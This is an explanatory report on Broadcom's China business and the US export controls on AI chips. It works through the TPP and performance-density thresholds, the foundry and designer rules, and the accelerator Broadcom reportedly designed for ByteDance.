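# Broadcom's China business and US export controls on AI chips

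## What Broadcom sells to China and which chips US rules restrict

Broadcom, an American company based in Palo Alto, California, designs semiconductors and sells business software. Its main artificial intelligence (AI) products are accelerators that it designs to order for large technology companies, and switch chips that connect accelerators in data centres. It records more than $11 billion a year in revenue from China. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Discussion of those controls has mostly concerned graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells to many customers. Whether the controls cover Broadcom's products as fully as GPUs depends on how the rules define a restricted chip and, in some cases, on who is buying it.

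### Custom accelerators and switch chips

An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic for AI, mainly multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers, far faster than an ordinary processor. GPUs are accelerators for general sale, while a custom accelerator is designed for one customer's workloads. Custom accelerators are a type of application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), and Broadcom calls them XPUs.

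Broadcom's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for the fiscal year that ended on 2 November 2025, describes how the company and its customers divide the work on custom chips. The customer sets the specification. Broadcom contributes design blocks and the engineering that joins them. The blocks cover logic, processor cores, circuits that move data on and off the chip, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that sits beside the accelerator and feeds it data quickly. A foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design, then makes the silicon. TSMC of Taiwan produced about 95% of the wafers that Broadcom's contractors made for it in fiscal 2025. The buyers are operators of very large data centres, companies that build frontier AI models, and system integrators, and some of them buy whole racks of equipment instead of individual chips. A design for one of these customers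 may be worth little to anyone else, and Broadcom warns investors that it may be unable to resell custom products.

A switch chip sits inside a network switch and routes data between servers or accelerators. It reads each data packet's destination and sends the packet out through the right port. Broadcom's main switch chip families are Tomahawk and Jericho. Switch chips matter to AI because the largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so operators split the work across thousands of accelerators, which must repeatedly exchange partial results. When the network is slow, expensive accelerators sit idle. Broadcom's switch chips use Ethernet, the open standard also used in ordinary office networks, and Broadcom writes that they can support networks of tens of thousands of servers.

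AI chips now bring in more than half of Broadcom's revenue. According to Xinhua's *Broadcom Q3 revenue jumps 86 pct on strong AI demand* (2026), AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion out of a total of $29.59 billion in the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026, more than three times the AI figure of a year earlier. The $16.7 billion covers both custom accelerators and networking products.

### Revenue from China

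Broadcom recorded $11,155 million of revenue from China, including Hong Kong, in fiscal 2025. That was about 17% of the total.

| Fiscal year | Revenue from China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11,533 million | $35,819 million | 32% |
| 2024 | $10,483 million | $51,574 million | 20% |
| 2025 | $11,155 million | $63,887 million | 17% |

The data aggregator OpenCapital's *Geographic · Total net revenue* lists China revenue of $9.75 billion for 2021 and $11.64 billion for 2022. The dollar amount has hardly changed since 2023, but China's share of Broadcom's revenue has nearly halved because the rest of the company grew, so the smaller share doesn't show that export controls reduced sales there. Total revenue grew by 78% between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, and almost 70% of that growth came from software, where Broadcom had bought the large supplier VMware.

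Broadcom assigns revenue to a country mainly by where it ships the goods, or by the delivery address that a distributor, equipment maker or contract manufacturer specifies, so the $11 billion is not a measure of Chinese demand. A wireless chip sent to a phone factory in China counts as Chinese revenue even if the phone is sold in Ohio. Broadcom believes that a substantial portion of what it delivers to China goes into devices that its customers sell in the United States and Europe. Counted the same way, Singapore, a much smaller country, accounted for $10,796 million in fiscal 2025, almost as much as China.

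Broadcom's country totals can also understate its sales to Chinese companies. If a Chinese company orders servers from an assembler in Taiwan or equips a data centre in Malaysia, the chips inside may not be counted under China. The totals also cover everything Broadcom sells, including software and phone components, so they don't show how much of the Chinese revenue comes from AI.

The revenue table in Broadcom's more recent *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter that ended on 3 May 2026, is by region and does not show China separately. Asia Pacific accounted for $14,535 million of the $22,187 million total, up 79% from $8,100 million a year earlier. Broadcom counts these sales by delivery location too, so the increase may reflect where factories assemble AI servers more than where the buyers are.

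Broadcom's annual report discusses export controls briefly, without quantifying their effect or naming any product. Broadcom says the US government keeps adding companies to its restricted list and technologies to its list of prohibited exports, and that these measures "have had and may in the future have an adverse effect" on revenue, the supply chain and its ability to make or sell products. It expects such restrictions to "likely limit or prevent" business with certain customers or suppliers. It also mentions retaliation by other governments and the possibility that customers will turn to suppliers outside the restrictions or develop the products themselves. Companies write risk factors broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Broadcom does report that export restrictions have already hurt it, while it says tariffs have had no material impact on its results.

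### How the rules measure a chip

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, added advanced computing chips to the US control list (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022). BIS said it aimed to keep China from using such chips to modernise its military and extend surveillance. The new entry on the list is export control classification number (ECCN) 3A090. Its first version applied only to China and covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more (Arent Fox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022).

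A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the 2022 rule under the same title, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revision replaced the entry's original test with two simpler paragraphs, 3A090.a and 3A090.b, and extended the licence requirement to many more countries. BIS disagreed with a commenter who said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule, but it simplified the calculations.

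Two numbers now decide most cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out both formulas:

- Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.
- Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate computes A × B + C, the basic step of almost all AI arithmetic. The industry counts it as two operations, one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. Many accelerators run about twice as fast with numbers half as long. Multiplying by the bit length cancels most of that difference, so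 a fast 8-bit chip and a slower 16-bit chip can get the same result from the formula.

BIS works through the calculation for a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers. That is 300 MacTOPS, and 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers gets the same result, because 2 × 150 × 16 is also 4,800. The calculation is the same for GPUs, for Google's tensor processing units (TPUs, the accelerators Google builds for its own data centres) and for the custom accelerators Broadcom designs. Anyone with a datasheet can check whether a chip reaches 4,800 by multiplying its peak trillions of operations per second by the bit length.

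The rules for calculating TPP keep manufacturers from choosing a favorable figure. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. The calculation uses the chip's theoretical maximum speed, which BIS assumes is the highest value in the manufacturer's own literature. BIS disregards the large speed gains that some chips get by skipping zeros in the data. A custom accelerator with a single buyer may never have a public datasheet, so outsiders may have no way to check its TPP.

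The second formula, performance density, catches small chips that are powerful for their area. If the rules limited only TPP, a designer could divide one large chip into several small ones, each below the limit, and customers could buy more of them. The applicable die area includes only logic made on processes with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding silicon made on an older, planar process.

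| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 up to 5.92 |

A data-centre chip that performs 400 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 3,200. With 500 square millimetres of silicon, its density is 6.4 and it falls under 3A090.a. With 800 square millimetres, its density is 4.0 and it falls under 3A090.b. The chip would need more than 2,000 square millimetres to fall outside both paragraphs, far more than a single die can provide.

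A data-centre chip with about 800 square millimetres of silicon, close to the largest die that foundries can make in one piece, can have a TPP of just under 2,400 without meeting either paragraph. That is half the headline threshold and equals slightly less than 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A company that designs chips to order can aim for this ceiling from the start, which is relevant to the accelerator that Broadcom was reportedly designing for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

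These formulas apply regardless of what a chip is called or how many customers it has. In a note to the entry, BIS lists the types of chip that 3A090 includes: GPUs, tensor processing units, neural processors, in-memory processors, vision and text processors, co-processors and accelerators, adaptive processors, programmable logic and ASICs. A custom accelerator that reaches the thresholds is therefore subject to the same entry as a GPU that reaches them. The one large exemption is for chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, such as those in gaming PCs.

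The measure counts arithmetic and ignores the movement of data, so the classification of switch chips is a separate question.

A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of package. It does not apply to memory that shares a package with a logic chip if the package's main function is processing, so only the first two paragraphs matter for a finished accelerator. In 2023 BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries on the control list to cover products that contain a 3A090 chip, so an exporter cannot avoid the rules by putting the accelerator in a server first.

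### Licences and the Entity List

When a chip requires a licence, the exporter must get permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before shipping it. How hard that is depends on how BIS reviews applications. Under the 2023 rule, BIS presumed that it would refuse applications for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) relaxed this for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, which now get a case-by-case review if they meet certain conditions. One condition is that the chip was already commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. An off-the-shelf GPU can easily meet this condition, but an accelerator made only for one Chinese customer probably could not, so custom chips seem to be at a disadvantage here.

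An exporter also needs a licence to supply these chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even when the company's data centre is in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first imposed this requirement in November 2023 and restated it in guidance on 31 May (BIS, 2026).

The newest changes concern places and intermediaries more than chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It also formally withdrew a worldwide licence requirement from January 2025 that BIS had never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists four main changes, including new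 limits on rented computing and a stricter presumption for foundries, but no change to the 3A090 thresholds.

Malaysia is particularly important to Broadcom because the company's main warehouse is there and customers take ownership of most of its products in Penang. The new requirement exempts chips destined for companies that have American headquarters or an American parent, provided they meet reporting conditions, so Broadcom does not seem to need a licence for its own stock. But a non-American customer that takes delivery of a 3A090 chip in Penang may need one.

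The Entity List restricts exports according to who receives them. Exports to the organisations on it need a licence, and for many of them this includes items that could otherwise be exported without one. A chip well below every 3A090 threshold can therefore still need a licence if the buyer is a listed company. The list can also bind manufacturers outside the United States. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a note by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that when BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, foundries needed a licence to send them the chips they had ordered.

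The list's restrictions do not currently apply to a company merely because a listed company owns it. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that would extend the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, but it suspended the rule for a year that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

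## The accelerator Broadcom was reported to be designing for ByteDance

On 24 June 2024, Reuters reported that Broadcom was working with ByteDance on an advanced AI processor. The story, which The Edge Malaysia carried, cited two unnamed sources. They said the chip was a custom 5-nanometre accelerator that TSMC would manufacture and that it would comply with US export restrictions. ByteDance and Broadcom did not respond to repeated requests for comment, and TSMC declined to comment.

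The two people said design work was well underway, but the project had not reached tapeout, the point at which a designer hands a finished design to the foundry. They did not expect TSMC to start manufacturing in 2024. They said ByteDance wanted lower costs and a stable supply of high-end chips. Another source told Reuters that ByteDance had set aside $2 billion for Nvidia chips in 2023. Reuters also found 15 openings for ASIC designers on ByteDance's website. The listings are public evidence that ByteDance was designing its own chips, but they don't show that Broadcom was helping.

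Analysts commonly inferred that ByteDance was one of Broadcom's three largest custom-chip customers. In December 2024 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that three very large customers could create a market of $60 billion to $90 billion in fiscal 2027, but he did not name them. Analysts usually assumed they were Google, Meta and ByteDance. Broadcom has publicly named ByteDance as a buyer of its switches, which shows that the companies do business but not whether that business includes accelerators.

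### How fast a compliant chip could be

Neither source gave Reuters a performance figure, so outsiders cannot check whether the chip would have complied with US export controls. The thresholds in those controls limit how fast a compliant chip could have been.

Suppose the chip had one die of 800 square millimetres. Multiplying the density limits by that area turns them into TPP limits: a density of 3.2 corresponds to a TPP of 2,560, and a density of 5.92 to a TPP of 4,736. There are then three ranges above a TPP of 1,600, where the controls begin:

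- From 1,600 up to 2,400, the density is between 2.0 and 3.0. That is too low for 3A090.b at this level of TPP, and the chip escapes both paragraphs.
- From 2,400 up to 4,736, the density is between 3.0 and 5.92, and the chip falls under 3A090.b.
- From 4,736 upwards, the chip falls under 3A090.a.

The ceiling for an uncontrolled chip is therefore a TPP of just under 2,400. A smaller die lowers it to 1,920 at 600 square millimetres and to 1,600 at 500 or less. Putting two 800-square-millimetre dies in one package would raise it only to 2,560, if the two dies count as one chip.

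Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under the same thresholds, deriving it from the unrestricted H100 design. Both chips have dies of about 814 square millimetres.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest uncontrolled chip, 800 mm² | just under 300 | just under 2,400 | just under 3.0 | neither |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | neither |
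| Fastest 3A090.b chip, 800 mm² | just under 592 | just under 4,736 | just under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |

An uncontrolled Broadcom chip of this size could have beaten the H20 by only about 1% on TPP, and it would have had less than a sixth of the H100's. Raw speed therefore explains the project poorly. Price explains it better, and so does fit, since a company that runs the same few models for hundreds of millions of users can leave out circuits it doesn't need. Memory bandwidth, which TPP doesn't count, also matters because a chip running a trained model often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. The H20 has faster memory than the original H100, and a custom chip could also have combined slow arithmetic with fast memory.

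The H20 was below the thresholds, but in April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required a licence to export it, or any other Nvidia chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth, to China. The government imposed this requirement by notifying Nvidia directly, without changing 3A090, and could presumably have sent Broadcom a similar notice. Reuters' sources could only describe compliance with the rules as they stood in June 2024.

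A faster chip could also have been legal under License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing), which lets an exporter notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of a planned shipment instead of applying for a licence, though BIS can still object. The exception covers chips under 3A090 going to China, except data-centre chips that meet 3A090.a, according to BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* (2024). In a statement on the website OMB.report, BIS confirms that it meant the exception to include data-centre chips under 3A090.b. With a notification, ByteDance's chip could have had a TPP of almost 4,736, nearly twice the uncontrolled limit but less than a third of the H100's. Reuters' sources did not say whether "compliant" meant a chip that needed no permission or one that would rely on this exception.

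The 5-nanometre process did not make the chip controlled, because neither paragraph of 3A090 has a threshold for process size. Makers of phone processors use equally advanced processes. A finer process lets a designer fit more arithmetic units into each square millimetre, which makes it easier to exceed the density limit, but the designer can choose not to. Nvidia stayed under the limit with the H20 by keeping a large die and switching off many of the arithmetic units. The process matters more to the foundry, because since January 2025 BIS has told foundries to presume that many advanced chips are controlled.

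### The control on high-bandwidth memory

Six months after the Reuters story, BIS began to control HBM under 3A090.c. An accelerator for large models would very probably use HBM, but 3A090.c would not have applied to the finished chip, because the control exempts memory already packaged with a processor.

The HBM control has its main effect earlier, when the memory is still a separate product. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* explains that exporters need a licence to send HBM to China or to Chinese companies abroad. If ByteDance bought HBM stacks itself and had a Chinese factory package them with its own processor, the supplier would need a licence or an exception. If Broadcom bought the stacks and sent them to a packaging plant in Taiwan, the memory would reach ByteDance only inside a finished chip. For HBM, therefore, working with an American design partner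 had a legal advantage over ByteDance completing the design alone.

BIS created an exception for some separate HBM, but the conditions are strict. According to ArentFox Schiff, the memory's bandwidth density must be below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, the exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries, and the chip's designer must buy the memory directly. The memory must go straight to the packaging site, which must confirm in writing that it returned the packaged chips to the designer. These conditions let suppliers use packaging plants in China while making it harder to stockpile loose memory there.

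### The report that the project was cancelled

TweakTown's *ByteDance's custom chip made by Broadcom has been canceled* reported in 2025 a loss to Broadcom of $2 billion to $3 billion. The story attributes the news to "Korean media" without naming a publication. It consists mostly of two posts on X by an account called @Jukanlosreve and quotes nobody from Broadcom or ByteDance.

The posts don't support the headline. In one, the account wrote that Chinese customers were cutting their orders for CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging processors with HBM, and that Broadcom's ByteDance project "has also been suspended", which means it may resume. The wording suggests that the account was copying an analyst's note, since it includes a forecast introduced by "we believe", but TweakTown names no analyst.

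The estimated loss of $2 billion to $3 billion comes from the account's other post, which attributes it to a different cause, "the TikTok ban", the US law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or close it. TweakTown combined the two claims. The post doesn't explain how the account made the estimate or over what period Broadcom would lose the money. TSMC had not been due to start production in 2024, so most of any loss would have been sales that Broadcom hoped to make later.

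Other details in the post are doubtful. It ranks Google, Amazon Web Services and ByteDance as Broadcom's largest ASIC customers, but most analysts named Meta instead of Amazon. It also puts the three customers' combined revenue at up to $20 billion, though Broadcom's AI revenue for all of fiscal 2024, including networking, was $12.2 billion. Broadcom's accounts don't break down revenue from China by product, so they can't be used to settle the matter.

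An anonymous account reported that the project was suspended in 2025 and blamed tighter US controls on designs that use HBM. Although 3A090.c does not cover finished accelerators, a suspension is still plausible because the January 2025 foundry rule made it harder for TSMC to produce advanced chips for Chinese customers. The evidence does not establish that the project was cancelled, and the figure of $2 billion to $3 billion is best ignored.

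### ByteDance's other suppliers

ByteDance kept looking for custom chips. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ByteDance had agreed to buy millions of ASICs from Qualcomm, the American smartphone chip maker. The Next Web's *The Qualcomm-ByteDance ASIC deal works around US export controls by design* describes a second part of the agreement, under which Qualcomm would help bring ByteDance's existing chip design into volume production. Both chips would reportedly stay within the US thresholds. Qualcomm declined to comment on the details. ByteDance's own chip might derive from the Broadcom project, but no source links the two.

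The thresholds apply to each chip and do not limit how many a buyer can order. A million chips just under a TPP of 2,400 would have the combined peak arithmetic of about 150,000 H100s. They would need more power, networking and software work to do the same job, and would be less practical for training a large model. But an operator answering users' requests can spread them over many chips, so buying more chips is a workable way around the speed limit for that use.

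The relationship with Qualcomm looked less settled a month later. According to Constantin (2026), in *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance*, Reuters reported that the two companies were discussing custom design services, and its sources stressed that they had signed nothing. One source said the talks involved video processing units. These may have been separate from the chips in Bloomberg's report, so the two stories don't necessarily conflict. Chen (2026), in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*, reported that ByteDance was also working with Qualcomm on a central processor, partly to help secure foundry capacity. A design partner with large orders at TSMC can help with access to manufacturing capacity as well as engineering.

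Qualcomm was meanwhile preparing a wider range of chips for the same market. *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips* (James, 2026) reported that the company planned accelerators slow enough to meet the export thresholds, despite the "nudging" of Chinese buyers towards the Chinese chip suppliers Huawei and Cambricon.

In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was in advanced talks with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. According to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek's custom AI chips for data centers* (2026), the companies had not finalised the deal or disclosed its volume, but ByteDance could become MediaTek's second-largest ASIC customer after Google. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (Manoj, 2026, *ByteDance nears chip supply deal with MediaTek for data centres*). Choosing a Taiwanese designer would not have freed ByteDance from the US limits.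 杨 (2026) wrote in *消息称字节跳动洽谈采购联发科 AI 芯片用于数据中心*, a Chinese-language summary of Bloomberg's story, that US rules allow such arrangements as long as the computing power stays below a set threshold.

ByteDance may also have been able to buy much faster chips. The January 2026 licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 also covers AMD's comparable MI325X, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so one H200 matches the peak speed of between six and seven chips at the uncontrolled limit. In May, Reuters' sources named ByteDance among about 10 Chinese companies that had US approval to buy the H200.

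Few of these chips arrived. In February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) attributes the delay in May to American export rules and security concerns in Beijing. Shipments had begun by July, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, described the number as "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

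Figures a House committee released in November show how far approvals exceeded deliveries. The Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that BIS had approved 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips for companies with Chinese ties by 11 May 2026, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD had requested. Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000. The article gives no number for ByteDance. Nvidia said that week that it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite the approvals.

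### Demand for chips designed outside China

By December 2026 ByteDance was moving part of its 2027 budget for Nvidia chips and rented computing to Chinese alternatives. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, adds that ByteDance planned to spend more on its own AI chips while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon. ByteDance and the other companies shifting their budgets had not decided how much to move, because they were waiting to see how strictly the US would enforce its November rule on remote access and foundries.

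This shift is weak evidence that ByteDance has stopped wanting foreign custom chips. The budgets in question were for Nvidia, and a chip ByteDance designs itself may still depend on a foreign partner, as the reported arrangement with Qualcomm does. The reported approaches to Broadcom, Qualcomm and MediaTek over little more than two years suggest steady demand, though all three come from unnamed sources and no report confirms a delivery. ByteDance also had the money, as 杨 reported that it was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year's.

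Chinese suppliers could reduce that demand, since they compete most directly with slower chips. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that a Tencent executive told analysts in November that the company could run its existing models on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, while Tencent's president said that training its next model would take longer. Chips below the US thresholds are also best suited to running existing models. But Chinese factories currently cannot make enough accelerators to meet demand, AsiaOne reports, and TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers. ByteDance's access to custom chips may therefore depend more on which foundry is allowed to make them than on who designs them.

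## Rules on foundries, chip designers and rented computing

Before shipping a chip, a foundry has to know whether it is controlled. If a custom accelerator has no public datasheet, often only its designer knows its total processing performance (TPP). The foundry knows the manufacturing process and die size, which limit how fast the chip could be but don't show its actual speed.

A foundry can't easily work out how powerful a customer's finished product will be. Contracts can forbid it from analysing the customer's design files, and a design file is hard to convert into a performance figure anyway, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) acknowledged in its January 2025 foundry rule. A customer can also have another company package the chip, so several modest dies could leave the foundry separately and then be combined in one powerful product.

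In 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator from Huawei, and found a die that TSMC had manufactured. Huawei is on the Entity List, and TSMC said it had not supplied the company since September 2020. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, but BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

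BIS had already advised foundries on how to spot such orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) suggested comparing a new customer's design files with those received from companies on the Entity List, which works only if the new design resembles an old one. In 2023 it also made the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and HBM a warning sign. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the 3A090 thresholds, so a customer could avoid the warning sign by staying below 50 billion.

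### The January 2025 presumption

The foundry rule reversed the burden of proof. BIS writes in the rule that the risk of designers misstating a chip's performance "is not hypothetical", though the rule doesn't mention Huawei.

When a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip from a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or one with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. Taken literally, this covers the processor in almost every new phone. The presumption binds only foundries and packaging companies, so a distributor that later resells the chip classifies it in the ordinary way. There are three ways to overcome it:

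- **Designer's statement:** an approved or authorised designer gives the chip's TPP and performance density, and the figures show that it is not a 3A090.a chip.
- **Foundry's count:** the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **Packaging company's count:** a packaging company that BIS has approved packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

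For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028. BIS listed 24 approved packaging companies, including TSMC and Samsung, but has no equivalent list of approved foundries, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) points out.

The foundry estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. This usually gives too high a figure, so in close cases the foundry may estimate the count from the design file instead.

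A large accelerator has too many transistors to overcome the presumption by its transistor count. Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, and at that density a chip would reach the 30 billion limit at about 305 square millimetres. An 800-square-millimetre chip, the size considered above for ByteDance, would have about 79 billion. Only a designer's statement could overcome the presumption for such a chip, however slow it was.

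A chip could stay under the transistor limit and still exceed the TPP threshold of 4,800. The H100 has a TPP of roughly 200 for every billion transistors, so a smaller version with 29 billion would have a TPP of about 5,700. BIS therefore looks too confident in calling it "very unlikely" that a chip under the limit is an advanced AI chip. A chip like that smaller H100 would still fall under 3A090.a, because the attestation removes only the presumption, and a foundry that knew its real performance would need whatever licence applied.

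### Approved and authorised designers

Broadcom is on the January 2025 list of 33 approved designers, along with Nvidia and AMD. Qualcomm and MediaTek, the other two companies that ByteDance reportedly approached about custom chips, are also on the list. BIS and other agencies chose the companies based on factors including their export record, ownership and history of buying advanced chips.

Authorised designers are companies that BIS has not yet vetted but trusts temporarily. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of the countries BIS groups as close partners, and they cannot be located in China or have a Chinese ultimate parent. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry sends to BIS every quarter with a questionnaire. Some of the questions are basic, such as whether the designer lacks a website, whether it is overpaying and whether the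 final destination is a freight forwarder.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally planned to tighten authorised designer status on 13 April 2026. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a company counts as authorised only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS said the delay would give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. It expected about 20 more approved designers as a result.

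The rules therefore rely heavily on an approved designer's word, and in practice they are looser for custom accelerators than for GPUs. Many buyers test Nvidia's chips and would notice if the published speed were wrong. With a custom chip, the figure Broadcom gives TSMC may be the only one outsiders see. Broadcom would have a lot to lose by misstating it, since BIS can remove a company from the approved list and approved designers also serve many non-Chinese customers.

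### Who designed a custom chip

The five definitions that the rule adds to the regulations do not include "designer". This hardly matters for most chips, because the company that designs the chip also orders it. It could matter if ByteDance specified the architecture of an accelerator and Broadcom turned it into a physical layout and ordered the wafers from TSMC, because either company might then be considered the designer.

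If Broadcom is the designer, its statement overcomes the presumption as long as the chip is below the 3A090.a thresholds. If ByteDance is the designer, no one can give a valid statement, because a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China cannot be an approved or authorised designer.

The wording favours treating Broadcom as the designer, though not decisively. The section on quarterly reports refers to chips that the foundry sold "to the integrated circuit designer", so BIS seems to have assumed that the designer is the foundry's customer. BIS also reasons that a company can't vouch for the performance of a chip it didn't design, and Broadcom would know the performance of a chip it had laid out. But the approved list includes Alphabet and Meta, which have both developed accelerators with Broadcom, so BIS apparently accepts that a company can be a designer even if it leaves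 much of the physical design to a partner.

Whether Broadcom or its customer counts as the chip's designer makes no difference for Google's TPU, since Alphabet and Broadcom are both approved. For a Chinese customer, it could decide whether TSMC may ship the chip without a licence. There is a stronger case for treating ByteDance as the designer in the reported arrangement in which Qualcomm would bring ByteDance's existing design into production, because ByteDance would have done more of the design work. A cautious foundry would ask BIS for an advisory opinion before shipping.

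### Design help as an export

A custom chip project involves sharing much more technology with the customer than Nvidia needs to share to sell a GPU. That technology can also need an export licence. ECCN 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing the chips in 3A090, so Broadcom would need a licence to send engineers in China the detailed design of an accelerator above the thresholds, even if no foundry ever made the chip.

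This control generally does not cover help with a slower chip. However, under the control list's general note on technology, know-how required to reach a controlled level of performance stays controlled even when used in a lesser product. Broadcom reuses design blocks across projects, so it would have to check whether any block it shared was specifically responsible for a faster chip's controlled performance. It could avoid much of this problem by keeping the layout to itself and sending the files only to TSMC in Taiwan. ByteDance would then receive finished chips and instructions for programming them.

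Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States normally counts as an export, known as a deemed export. BIS did not apply this rule to the regional stability controls it placed on advanced computing items in 2022, according to a summary in the National Law Review. Under those controls, a Chinese engineer at Broadcom's offices in California could work on files for a fast accelerator without a licence, but emailing them to Shanghai would require one.

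Advice that conveys no controlled technology is not an export. Other rules restrict Americans' support for advanced chip production at factories in China, but they would not apply to a chip TSMC made in Taiwan.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, complained that the rule burdens many chips that have little to do with AI. It asked BIS to exempt any chip with fewer than 10 billion transistors.

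That limit could still exempt chips covered by 3A090.a. A chip with the H100's density and speed per transistor would have a TPP of almost 2,000 at just under 10 billion transistors, and its performance density of about 19 would bring it under 3A090.a. The association also proposed a narrower exemption, for chips with neither HBM nor an equivalent capability such as direct die-to-die connections. That exemption seems better because it would exclude most serious AI accelerators.

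Its objection about timing is hard to answer. A foundry that relies on a packaging company's count needs the attestation before it ships the wafers. The packaging company has not assembled anything by then, so it can only attest to what it plans to build.

The association also asked BIS to leave dummy transistors out of the transistor count. These do no computing but help the manufacturing steps work evenly across the wafer. The rule requires foundries that estimate the count from a design file to include "passive" transistors, which may or may not mean dummy transistors. The association made other requests about foundries' own test chips and about wafers that several customers share for prototypes. It suggested a limit of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each shared production run, too few to equip a large data centre. It also asked for a listed company's approval to cover its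 subsidiaries, which the rule does not mention.

BIS changed nothing but the date in its April 2026 amendment and did not respond to any of these points there.

### Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies

The guidance of 31 May 2026 restated that chips under 3A090 need a licence even when a Chinese company buys them through a subsidiary abroad. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggests that an 18-month enforcement gap may have let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs without a licence. It also cites Bloomberg as reporting that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap.

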